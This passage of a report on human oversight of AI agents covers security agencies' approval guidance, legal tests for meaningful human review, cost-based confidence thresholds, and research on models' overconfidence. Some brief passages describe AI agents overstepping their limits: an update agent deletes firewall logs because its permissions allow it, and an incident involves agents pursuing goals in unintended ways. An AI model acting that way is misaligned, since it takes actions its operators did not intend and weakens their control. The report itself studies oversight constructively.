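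MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, uses levels to decide how much scrutiny an agent gets before launch, whereas Dayos uses tiers to govern the approval of individual actions. MSD grades each agent on a five-level scale based on the scope of its actions and permissions, the data it uses and the human oversight it has. Agents at the lowest levels go through a light process, those in the middle need an AI impact assessment, and higher ones go to a review of the company's technical architecture, with testing where appropriate. MSD considers monitoring insufficient for the highest levels. It is building software that enforces its policies while the agent runs, and will not enable those levels until the software is in place. A large organisation probably needs to approve both agents and actions, since a careful launch review gives little evidence that a particular later action,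 such as a $900 refund, is correct.

### Advice from security agencies

In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Its general advice, which is stricter than Singapore's, is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and should never give them broad or unrestricted access.

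The same document also explains how to control high-impact actions, because an agent approved for low-risk work can stray into a dangerous task. In one of its scenarios, an employee outside the IT group asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because its permissions allow both.

The agencies recommend human approval before any action where an error would do serious damage, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They also recommend quarantining requests to delete logs until a person has reviewed them. They suggest approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and agreement among several agents and a person for high-stakes ones. They recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The Dayos method is similar but uses feasibility of review instead of likelihood.

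The agencies recommend that designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. They also recommend that agents stop and escalate in uncertain situations, and the agent may be the only one that can tell it is uncertain. Organisations can follow both recommendations if the designer sets the rule for approval and the agent supplies only an estimate of its confidence. For example, a shop could require approval for every refund above $200, however confident the agent is, and use the agent's confidence only to send additional cases to staff.

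Later Australian notices repeat the advice. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended giving agents minimum permissions and requiring human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions". In August, after an incident it linked to agents pursuing goals in unintended ways, it advised individuals as well to have a person review, approve and monitor what an agent does (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The joint guidance tells organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly, but it has no specific test for approvers who do not read what they approve.

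Australia's own government standard for agents is more flexible. The Digital Transformation Agency requires either a human in the loop or a human "on the loop", meaning the system runs by itself while people observe and intervene when needed. A government agency could therefore meet this criterion without anyone approving an action in advance. Parts of the standard use the word "must", but the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) called it a "best practice approach" in its June announcement, so reading the standard as advice is safer.

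The joint guidance also refers readers to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and to NIST's guide to zero trust, a security approach in which a system verifies every request. Both documents are older than the current generation of agents. The risk framework is voluntary and calls on organisations to define and document their human oversight processes, but it does not tie particular controls to levels of autonomy.

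### What counts as human review in law

#### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply, for example when a contract makes the automated decision necessary, but the company must then let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result. A decision about a $50 refund would rarely be significant enough, but refusing to return $5,000 to someone who cannot afford the loss might be.

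According to the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a company "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) also recommends examining the reviewer's diligence and independence. An experienced manager with full authority over refunds could meet the first two requirements but still lack diligence if they approve refunds without checking them.

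Because the employee's click doesn't satisfy the GDPR, the law treats the decision as fully automated. The decision can still be legal if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies and the company has the safeguards that go with it. A company that believes the click exempts it from Article 22 will probably have neither an exception nor the safeguards.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended this reasoning to cases where the person works for another company. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always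 refused the loan when the score was too low.

The judgment matters for agents that only suggest. A shop might buy a fraud score from an outside company and have an employee refuse customers who score badly. If the employee nearly always follows the score, and the refusal has serious enough effects, the score may count as the decision, even though the software that produced it has no write access. This is more likely in recruitment, where the effects are plainly significant. X0PA, another company in IMDA's framework, has recruiters make the shortlist and the final selection with the help of its matching scores. Its design puts people at the right points, but in the EU the legal question would be how much weight the recruiters give the scores.

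The court did not set a percentage. A high acceptance rate is ambiguous, so a company that wants to prove real human involvement needs other evidence, such as how much time its reviewers spend and what other information they consult.

The GDPR does not set graduated levels of oversight like Canada's. In a checklist on human oversight, the EDPS (2026), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, recommends graduated oversight in general terms. It says high-risk processing needs more formal and fail-safe oversight, while lighter arrangements may be enough for other processing.

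#### The UK

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful" further, but ministers can do so by regulation. Clicking to approve a decision without reading it would almost certainly not count, because otherwise the word "meaningful" would add nothing.

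Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. UK law now allows most significant automated decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. In May 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, was still consulting on guidance about these safeguards. Its draft impact assessment (ICO, 2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

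#### California

California's privacy regulator has the most explicit test. Its rules on automated decision-making cover technology that replaces human decisions or substantially replaces them, and human involvement counts only if the reviewer

1. knows how to interpret and use the output,
2. reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information, and
3. has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

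An employee who clicks without reading fails the requirement to review and analyse, whatever their training or authority. If the test is not met, the company must notify people before using the technology. It must also generally let them opt out or, failing that, appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Companies that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply to decisions about finance and lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, so they do not cover an ordinary shop refund.

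#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates oversight mainly through design requirements. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risk, the context and the system's level of autonomy. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

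Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to intervene, but not that they do so. A developer could therefore meet all of its requirements and sell the system to an employer whose staff approve everything. Of the laws discussed here, it deals least directly with careless approval, although an employer who knew of the problem would have trouble arguing that its oversight was adequate. The one strict exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for policing and border control.

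These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and eligibility for public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. A shop's refund agent is in neither group, but an agent that decides claims for public benefits would be covered from December 2027.

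### Controls at each level of autonomy

The table lists the controls in these documents for each of five levels of autonomy. The Canadian entries bind only federal departments, and the privacy laws apply only to decisions that seriously affect someone. The AI Act will add its design requirements for high-risk systems at every level. For an online shop that refunds ordinary purchases, nearly everything in the table is advice.

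The binding rules do not distinguish between an agent that acts within limits and one that acts alone; only the non-binding guidance does. A cap on payments reduces the possible loss, but the agent still issues a $40 refund below the cap without a person deciding.

| Autonomy level | Binding, where the rule applies | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Read-only:** looks up orders and summarises claims | Canada: a summary that helps an officer decide is within the directive. GDPR: a score can itself be the decision if staff draw strongly on it | Give the agent only the access its task needs (IMDA, Australian Signals Directorate) |
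| **Propose-only:** drafts refunds for an employee to issue | Canada, Levels III and IV: a person makes the final decision. GDPR, UK and California: without real human involvement, the decision counts as automated | Train reviewers; track override rates and response times (IMDA) |
| **Act-with-approval:** issues a refund after an employee agrees | Same as propose-only | Require approval for high-stakes, irreversible and atypical actions; refuse by default if nobody can answer (IMDA). Let designers decide which actions need approval (Australian Signals Directorate) |
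| **Act-within-limits:** issues refunds up to a cap and escalates the rest | Canada: only Levels I and II allow the system to decide. GDPR: the company needs an exception and must normally offer human intervention. UK: notice, comment, human intervention and contest. California: notice, plus an opt-out or human appeal | Fix the limits in software and require approval above them (IMDA). Check permissions at each request (Australian Signals Directorate) |
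| **Act-alone:** issues any refund without asking | Same as act-within-limits | Use only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks (Australian Signals Directorate). Have people observe and intervene when needed (Digital Transformation Agency) |

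## How does a confidence threshold decide between acting and asking?

An agent that issues refunds within limits needs a rule for which claims to pass to an employee. With a confidence threshold, the agent acts on a claim when it is sure enough of its decision and asks an employee otherwise. This separates a clear $40 claim from a doubtful $40 claim, which a cap on the amount would treat alike. Where to set the threshold depends on how much time and money asking takes, how much harm a mistake does, and what share of mistakes the reviewer catches.

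### The basic rule

Suppose the agent is right about a refund with probability *p*. Asking an employee costs *c*, a wrong refund costs *w*, and a correct one costs nothing extra. Assume for now that the employee always decides correctly. If the agent acts, the expected cost is the chance of an error times its price, (1 − *p*) × *w*. If it asks, the cost is *c*. The agent should therefore act only when (1 − *p*) × *w* is no more than *c*, which means

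*p* ≥ 1 − *c*/*w*.

If asking takes ten minutes of an employee's time at $30 an hour, *c* is $5. The threshold is then 90% for a refund where an error would cost $50, and 99% where it would cost $500. If an error would cost less than $5, the agent should never ask.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits the idea to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on pattern-recognition systems that could "reject" an input instead of classifying it. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) restates the rule for language-model agents and proves that if the agent's estimates are perfectly calibrated, 1 − *c*/*w* is the only threshold that minimises expected cost.

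They also proved that a constant bias in the estimates raises the cost. In the refund example, the added cost grows with the size of the possible error. If an error costs $50, an agent that overstates its confidence by 5 percentage points will pay a refund when its true chance of being right is only 85%. The expected loss is then $7.50, compared with $5 for asking. If an error costs $500, the same agent will pay when its true chance is 94%, and the expected loss is $30. Whether models' confidence estimates are accurate enough to avoid these losses is an empirical question.

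A shop could put the costs in the prompt and let the model decide when to ask, but this seems unreliable. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models a stated accuracy for each case, so the models did not have to estimate it. GPT-5-mini asked about half the time when the stated accuracy was 53%, while GPT-5-nano asked about half the time when it was 91%. Telling another small model, Qwen3.5-9B, that a wrong answer cost four times as much as asking barely raised its share of cost-optimal decisions, from 62.0% to 63.9%. The share reached 78.8% only when the model could also reason at length first. Stronger models may well do better, but the model only has to supply the estimate, because ordinary code can compare it with the threshold.

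### Why one threshold does not fit every action

Suppose that on one day the agent is 95% confident in each of 1,000 refunds, and that it is well calibrated. An error would cost $50 on 900 of them and $500 on the other 100.

| Policy | Cost of the 900 small cases | Cost of the 100 large cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% threshold for everything (agent never asks) | $2,250 | $2,500 | $4,750 |
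| 99% threshold for everything (agent always asks) | $4,500 | $500 | $5,000 |
| 90% for small cases, 99% for large ones | $2,250 | $500 | $2,750 |

Using either threshold alone costs the shop at least $2,000 a day more than using both. The lower one lets through five $500 errors, and the higher one wastes employees' time on 900 refunds that the agent could have handled more cheaply.

A single type of decision may need two thresholds, because the agent can make two kinds of error with different costs. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a model predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. In its illustrative costs, a missed warm day costs 100 units, a false alarm costs 3 and an expert review costs 1. If the model predicts a safe day, the rule calls for review whenever the chance of error is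 above 1%. If it predicts a harmful day, the rule calls for review only when that chance is above 33%. For the refund agent, wrongly refusing a refund and wrongly paying one will rarely cost the same, so the agent should not treat 95% confidence the same way for refusals and payments.

The hard part in practice is estimating *w*. It can be smaller than the refund, if the customer sends the money back, or much larger, if the mistake shows fraudsters a loophole. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju list their assumption that costs are known and fixed as one limitation of their work. A shop that can't estimate *w* can still check a proposed threshold by solving the formula for the *w* it implies. With *c* at $5, a 95% threshold makes sense only if an error costs about $100. If the manager who chose 95% thinks an error costs $1,000, the threshold should be 99.5%.

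### When doing nothing is also possible

The basic rule chooses between acting and asking, but an agent can often also do nothing. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research system that read a user's email and offered to create calendar appointments. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment, then chose whichever of doing nothing, asking or acting had the highest expected value. This gives two thresholds. The system does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

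For a refund, let *p* be the probability that the shop owes the customer money. Wrongly paying costs $50, and wrongly not paying costs, say, $20 in lost goodwill. Paying is better than asking when *p* is above 90%, as before. Not paying is better than asking when *p* × $20 is less than the $5 cost of asking, or when *p* is below 25%. The agent should ask when *p* is between 25% and 90%. As the cost of asking rises, this range narrows from both ends and disappears at about $14. Above that cost, the shop does best to let the agent decide on its own, although the agent will still make both kinds of mistake.

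Horvitz expected the thresholds to change with circumstances. The threshold for acting should rise when the user is concentrating on another task, because an unwanted calendar window is more annoying then, and fall when the user is in a hurry and loses more if the system fails to help. LookOut could also do less when it was unsure. If it could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. The refund agent could similarly prepare a draft or place a temporary hold, since both are easy to undo.

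### Scarce reviewers

Asking an employee who has forty requests waiting costs more than asking one who has none, because each new request delays the others. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models this with a cost of asking that depends on how busy the human experts are. If a long queue raises *c* from $5 to $10, the refund thresholds fall from 90% to 80% and from 99% to 98%. The agent then makes more decisions alone at the busiest times. This costs less with the staff available, but if it happens every December, the shop may decide it needs more reviewers.

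Some systems ignore the cost of errors and set the threshold by how many cases should go to people or stronger models. *LEASH* (2026) does this for agents that operate computers, where a weaker agent hands difficult tasks to a stronger one. It sets each threshold so that a chosen fraction of reference tasks triggers a handover. This makes planning easier, but the threshold would be the same whether errors cost $50 or $500.

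Single-decision formulas don't account for an agent taking many steps per task, when one uncertain step is enough to trigger a handover. If each of five steps has an independent 5% chance of crossing the threshold, about 23% of tasks will go to review. To account for this, *LEASH* sets its threshold for individual steps from the most uncertain step in each reference task.

Yu and colleagues show that with a fixed number of reviews, the best cases to review are those with the largest expected saving, which are not always the ones the agent is least confident about. Suppose the shop pays $5 per review and the reviewer is perfect. A refund with a $500 error cost and 97% confidence has an expected loss of $15, so reviewing it saves $10. A refund with a $50 error cost and 75% confidence has an expected loss of $12.50, so reviewing it saves $7.50. If the employee has time for only one, they should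 review the $500 case, even though the agent is more confident about it.

### When the reviewer misses errors

All of the figures so far assume that the employee never gets it wrong. Suppose instead that the employee catches a share *r* of wrong refunds and never rejects a correct one. Asking then costs *c* plus the errors that still get through, (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*) × *w*. Compared with acting alone, it saves only *r* × (1 − *p*) × *w*, so asking pays only when

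*p* < 1 − *c*/(*r* × *w*).

With *r* = 1, this is the original rule. With *r* = 0.136, a catch rate researchers have measured in human reviewers, the threshold drops from 90% to about 26.5% for $50 errors and from 99% to about 93% for $500 errors. The formula depends on *c*/*r*, so a $5 reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors gives the same threshold as a perfect reviewer who costs about $37.

The threshold fell to 30% because asking this reviewer is a worse option, not because the agent makes fewer mistakes. The agent is therefore not necessarily safe to act alone at 30% confidence. Take a refund with a $50 error cost and 50% confidence. If the agent acts, the expected loss is $25. If it asks this reviewer, the expected cost is $26.60, made up of the $5 fee and $21.60 in errors that get past the review. Acting is cheaper only because the review is so bad. A perfect reviewer would bring the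 cost of asking down to $5.

Taken literally, the formula sets the threshold at zero if reviewers catch 10% or fewer of $50 errors, so the agent should never ask, however unsure it is. A negligent shop whose staff approve everything could use this to justify removing the approval step without reducing the agent's authority. Removing a useless approval step may be reasonable, but the agent then acts without effective review, so the shop should limit what the agent can do.

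Better review is often worth paying for. Suppose a careful check costs $10 and catches 90% of errors. For the 50% case above, the expected cost is $12.50, which is half the cost of acting alone and slightly less than half the cost of asking the weak reviewer. The result is the same for a refund with a $500 error cost and 95% confidence, because the expected loss from acting alone is also $25. A company that measures only its reviewers' time would see that the careful check costs twice as much and might choose the weak reviewer.

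Reviewers also reject correct actions. If the employee catches every error but wrongly refuses 10% of valid refunds, at $20 each in lost goodwill, the threshold for $50 errors falls from 90% to about 87%. The effect is larger when most of the escalated cases were already correct. Yu and colleagues prove that escalating a set of cases improves accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate on those cases than the model. In their river data, the model was already right on about 93% of the days it escalated, so a reviewer who was right 90% of the time made the results less accurate. Accuracy alone is a poor guide, though, because such a reviewer could still reduce costs by catching the expensive errors.

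Their experiment also gives some support to the simple rule. On 1,208 test days, Chow's rule, using the model's own confidence, sent 31% of days to review and cost 0.416 units a day. A more elaborate estimator that combined six signals of uncertainty was slightly better at ranking the likely errors, but it sent 44% of days to review and cost 0.567 units a day. But across twelve prediction models, each method did better on six. This is one task with invented costs, so I would not rely on the exact numbers, but it suggests that a team can start with a plain threshold.

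*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when the probability estimates contain errors, Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off, and separate thresholds for different classes can do better. This is another reason for the shop to set a separate threshold for each type of refund and adjust it as results come in.

### Actions that always need a question

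Many designs combine the confidence threshold with other triggers. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives a rule in which the agent asks if any one of three conditions holds:

- its confidence is below the threshold,
- the action is irreversible, or
- the cost exceeds a budget.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent software, describes similar triggers and includes access to sensitive data as another. Under Roitman's rule, the other two conditions still apply even when confidence is high.

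The extra conditions are needed only because shops can rarely check whether an agent's confidence is accurate near 100%. An irreversible action has a large *w*, which already pushes the threshold towards that level. If sending a refund to the wrong bank account could cost $50,000, asking a $5 question is worthwhile unless the agent is at least 99.99% sure. To show with reasonable certainty that the agent errs less than once in 10,000 such cases, the shop would need about 30,000 cases in a row without an error. Few shops will ever have that many, and a fixed rule to ask doesn't require this evidence.

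A fixed rule is also harder to manipulate than a confidence threshold. A fraudster's convincing false story raises both the agent's confidence and the chance of a loss, so the threshold fails when the shop most needs it. But the rule still depends on employees catching errors. If they catch few in requests to change bank details, the shop should take away the agent's tool for making those changes.

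In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) use the term "delegation envelope" for the set of actions an agent may take without asking. In their example, a travel agent may rebook an employee's trip without asking if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It must escalate any international trip or visa risk. When the software has to infer whether a condition is met, such as whether a request falls within policy, more severe actions require higher confidence. The paper is a conceptual proposal and does not test how often such an agent makes mistakes.

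Rules that check one action at a time can miss steps that are allowed separately but unacceptable together, such as drafting a payment and then approving it. Ten refunds of $40 to the same customer would each pass a $200 budget, so the shop also needs a limit on the running total.

### Learning when to defer

A threshold on the agent's confidence doesn't account for whether the employee would do any better. "Learning to defer", a method that David Madras and colleagues began researching in 2018 and Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag developed in 2020, trains a system to consider the expert's abilities too. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that such a system defers when its expected loss is greater than the expert's plus the cost of asking. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) uses the same comparison to choose among several experts who charge different fees.

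Suppose an error costs $500 and asking an employee costs $5. The agent judges 80% of damage claims correctly, while employees, who see the same photographs, judge 75% correctly. On exceptions to the returns policy, the agent is right 92% of the time and employees are right 99% of the time.

| | Expected cost if the agent decides | Expected cost if an employee decides |
|---|---|---|
| Damage claim | $100 | $130 |
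| Policy exception | $40 | $10 |

With a 90% confidence threshold, the agent would send the damage claims to employees and handle the policy exceptions itself, when it should do the reverse. With a 99% threshold, it would send both. The agent can single out the policy exceptions for review only by comparing its confidence with the employees' accuracy.

Neither the agent nor the employee judges damage claims well, so the shop might do better to ask the customer for another photograph. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* calls this clarification, where the agent keeps the decision and asks for information that could settle it. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) makes a related objection to learning to defer. If a model has a patient's vital signs and a doctor knows the patient's history, handing the whole decision to either one leaves out the other's information. An employee who remembers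 that a batch of heaters arrived broken could tell the agent, which could combine that with the order record.

Learning to defer also needs data that a working system may not collect. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the system gets delayed human feedback, and only on the cases it escalates. A refund agent that never escalates its confident decisions would get no corrections on them. In the river experiment, two learning-to-defer methods cost 1.048 and 1.310 units a day, more than twice as much as Chow's rule. Yu and colleagues had adapted both methods to a fixed model and trained them on simulated experts, so this result is weak evidence against learning to defer in general.

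An agent that works in steps also has to decide when to ask. Waiting may bring useful evidence, but help matters most before the agent does something it can't undo. The refund agent should usually read the order before asking, since the order may contain the answer, and ask before it pays or promises the customer anything.

### An agent that is unsure what people want

So far, the designer has set the rule for when the agent asks. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would have its own reason to let a person stop it. In the paper's model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure how much the human values a possible action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to decide whether to allow it.

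Suppose the refund agent is considering a goodwill payment outside the normal policy. It estimates a 90% chance that the shop would gain $10 from the payment and a 10% chance that it would lose $50.

- Acting at once is worth 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $50 = $4.
- Doing nothing is worth $0.
- Asking a manager who knows which case it is, and who allows only good payments, is worth 0.9 × $10 = $9.

Asking gains $5 over the next best option because the manager's refusal gives the agent information it lacks. The agent therefore has no reason to bypass the manager, even though it thinks the payment is probably a good idea. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, proposing and waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Their basic game has no charge for asking. In this example, a $5 charge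 would make asking and the next best option equally good, which agrees with the 90% threshold for a $50 error.

The result depends on the human's judgment. If the manager approves at random, waiting is worth less than the $4 from acting at once. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. The robot also has less incentive to ask as it becomes more certain of the human's preferences. If it is completely certain, it has a reason to defer only if the human never makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that when the human is imperfect, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

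This argument is about ideal agents that maximise a person's interests, and a language model may not behave like one. But it shows that an agent can know every fact about an order and still have a good reason to ask, because it may have misunderstood what the shop wants. The *p* in the threshold formula should account for that possibility. An agent that is 99% sure that its refund follows the written policy, but only 80% sure that the shop wants the policy applied in this case, is at most 80% sure that the refund is right.

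### Meta's higher threshold for removing posts

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that its automated systems would need more confidence before removing posts. It had estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company raised its thresholds, used more than one layer of review for some removals, and shut down some error-prone systems. It also began to rely more on users to report less severe violations.

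A post that the system doesn't remove usually stays up, so this threshold mostly separates acting from doing nothing. If a wrongful removal does harm *w* and a harmful post left up does harm *h*, removal makes sense when *p* is at least *w*/(*w* + *h*). Raising the threshold therefore gives more weight to wrongful removals. A hypothetical threshold of 80% implies that a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed violation, and one of 90% implies that it is nine times as bad.

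Meta's later reports give figures for both kinds of error. The last two columns cover violent and graphic content on Facebook, measured as a share of content views.

| Period | Mistaken removals | Violent and graphic content | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 10–20% of removals | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | US mistakes down by half | About 0.09% | More sharing of such posts, and work to reduce mistakes |
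| Q2 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% | Increased | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | Less than 10% of Facebook removals worldwide | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which changed how it labelled samples |
| Q4 2025 | Steady, apart from a brief bug | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | About 9% of Facebook removals worldwide | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

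The clearest evidence of a trade-off is in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), where the company attributes the rise in violent content to its effort to reduce mistakes. The later figures are harder to interpret. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a change in measurement, so part of the threefold rise since 2024 is due to that change. The fall in the following quarter, reported in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), came from better detection, which can reduce missed violations without lowering the threshold. Most other categories stayed about the same throughout.

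The 75% drop in mistakes may also overstate how much the system's accuracy improved. A system that removes half as many posts will make about half as many wrongful removals even if it is no more accurate. The share of removals that were mistaken fell much less, from 10–20% to the roughly 9% on Facebook and 8% on Instagram in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The comparison is rough because the 75% is for the US and the recent shares are worldwide.

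An outside study found a larger increase in harm. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, compared Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives in the six months before and after the change. According to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, threats of violence rose from 1,800 to 7,600. But total comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, partly because Meta had started to recommend more political content. Threats per million comments rose by about two-thirds, from about 820 to about 1,360. Even that figure is uncertain, because the group classified the comments with language models that were about 79% accurate. Meta questioned the findings and said its own data showed stable levels of hate speech in 2025.

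## Is an agent's confidence accurate enough to use?

A confidence threshold needs an estimate of how likely the agent is to be right. In several 2026 tests, models overestimated that likelihood, often by a wide margin, and were nearly as confident about tasks they failed as about tasks they completed successfully. A shop can usually correct for a refund agent that is too confident by the same amount on every claim, but it can do much less if the agent is equally confident in good and bad refunds.

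### Where the number comes from

The simplest method is to have the agent state its confidence with each proposed refund. This takes almost no extra computation and works with any model. But an agent that has misread the returns policy will often be just as confident as one that has read it correctly. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* cites earlier research that found large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but training on human ratings could make their stated confidence too high.

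Software can also estimate an agent's confidence from token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each one. Low probabilities can be a sign of uncertainty, but they may only reflect a choice of wording. A model that always names Paris as the capital of France can still divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris". Probabilities can also be high when the agent is wrong. Once the agent has settled on the wrong amount, it may give every remaining token in the refund request a high probability.

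A third source is agreement between repeated runs. The shop runs the same claim five times, stopping before payment, and counts how many runs reach the same decision. This catches errors that occur by chance but misses those that recur in every run, and it costs five times as much. Different models can also agree and be wrong. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models predicted whether they would complete programming tasks. All three made the same prediction on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

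Finally, a separate predictor can learn from past cases how often the agent is right. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes one that uses the token probabilities from an agent's whole run. Unlike an automated approver, the predictor only outputs a confidence score. It may miss kinds of error that its training cases didn't include.

Some companies also sell "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of options and give a probability for each. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, now ranks decision models on calibration as well as accuracy. A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 99.5 out of 100, and a wrong one scores 9.5. At 60% confidence, the scores are 92 and 32, so a wrong answer loses fewer points when the model gave it with lower confidence. The best models averaged 73 in November 2026. According to Artificial Analysis, the score is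 equivalent to the average payoff, across all thresholds, from answering when confidence is above the threshold and passing the question on when it is below.

None of these methods can reliably detect false information that comes from outside the agent. If the warehouse scanned the wrong parcel, the agent could reason soundly and be very confident, and the refund would still be wrong.

### Why calibration alone is not enough

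Suppose the agent makes 1,000 refund decisions, gets 20 wrong, and gives every decision 98% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but a threshold can't separate the wrong decisions from the right ones. The agent would ask for human review of none of them at a 95% threshold and all of them at 99%. For a threshold to help, the agent must be less confident in the 20 wrong decisions than in the 980 right ones.

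Researchers evaluate an agent's confidence with two measures. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, usually calculated over groups of answers with similar confidence. The ranking score, which papers call AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

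### An experiment on when models ask

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. They used records of human decisions about hotel bookings, loan applications, offensive Wikipedia comments and films, with moral dilemmas for self-driving cars as an additional check.

Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and predicted the human decision. The prompt usually included an accuracy signal, such as the fact that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. In the second turn, the model saw its prediction and chose either to implement it or to escalate the case to a person. Most conditions had 250 cases.

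The researchers compared cases with different signals to estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. This switching point ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A figure above 100% means that, on the fitted trend, the model would escalate most cases even if the signal indicated perfect accuracy. Caution did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but the larger GPT-5 model was far less cautious than its smaller counterpart.

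The researchers then removed the signal. If a model escalated as often as it had with a 90% signal, they took 90% as its estimate of its own accuracy. These estimates were too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. The models' average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. Because this method infers confidence from choices, an estimate would be off if removing the signal also made the model more or less cautious for some other reason.

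The earlier figures for Qwen3.5-9B came from a test in which the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for escalating, so the right choice was to escalate whenever the signal was below 75%. The table compares how often Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5-mini made the right choice.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
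| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone improved Qwen3.5-9B's predictions but did not help overall, because the model also escalated less often. Stating the costs helped GPT-5-mini even at its lowest reasoning setting.

The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that read the accuracy from the signal, calculated the expected penalty for an error and compared it with the penalty for asking. The trained model made the right choice essentially 100% of the time, even on film preferences, which were not in its training data. Without the signal, it was right about 84% of the time. It still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy, typically choosing a figure between 75% and 85%. When the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for asking, only 48–68% of its choices were right. The training taught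 it to apply the threshold, which ordinary code can do, but not to estimate its own accuracy.

All eight models are older or smaller than current leaders such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and neither size nor family predicted their switching points. A team choosing a model today should therefore measure that model's switching points instead of relying on these.

### Biases that vary

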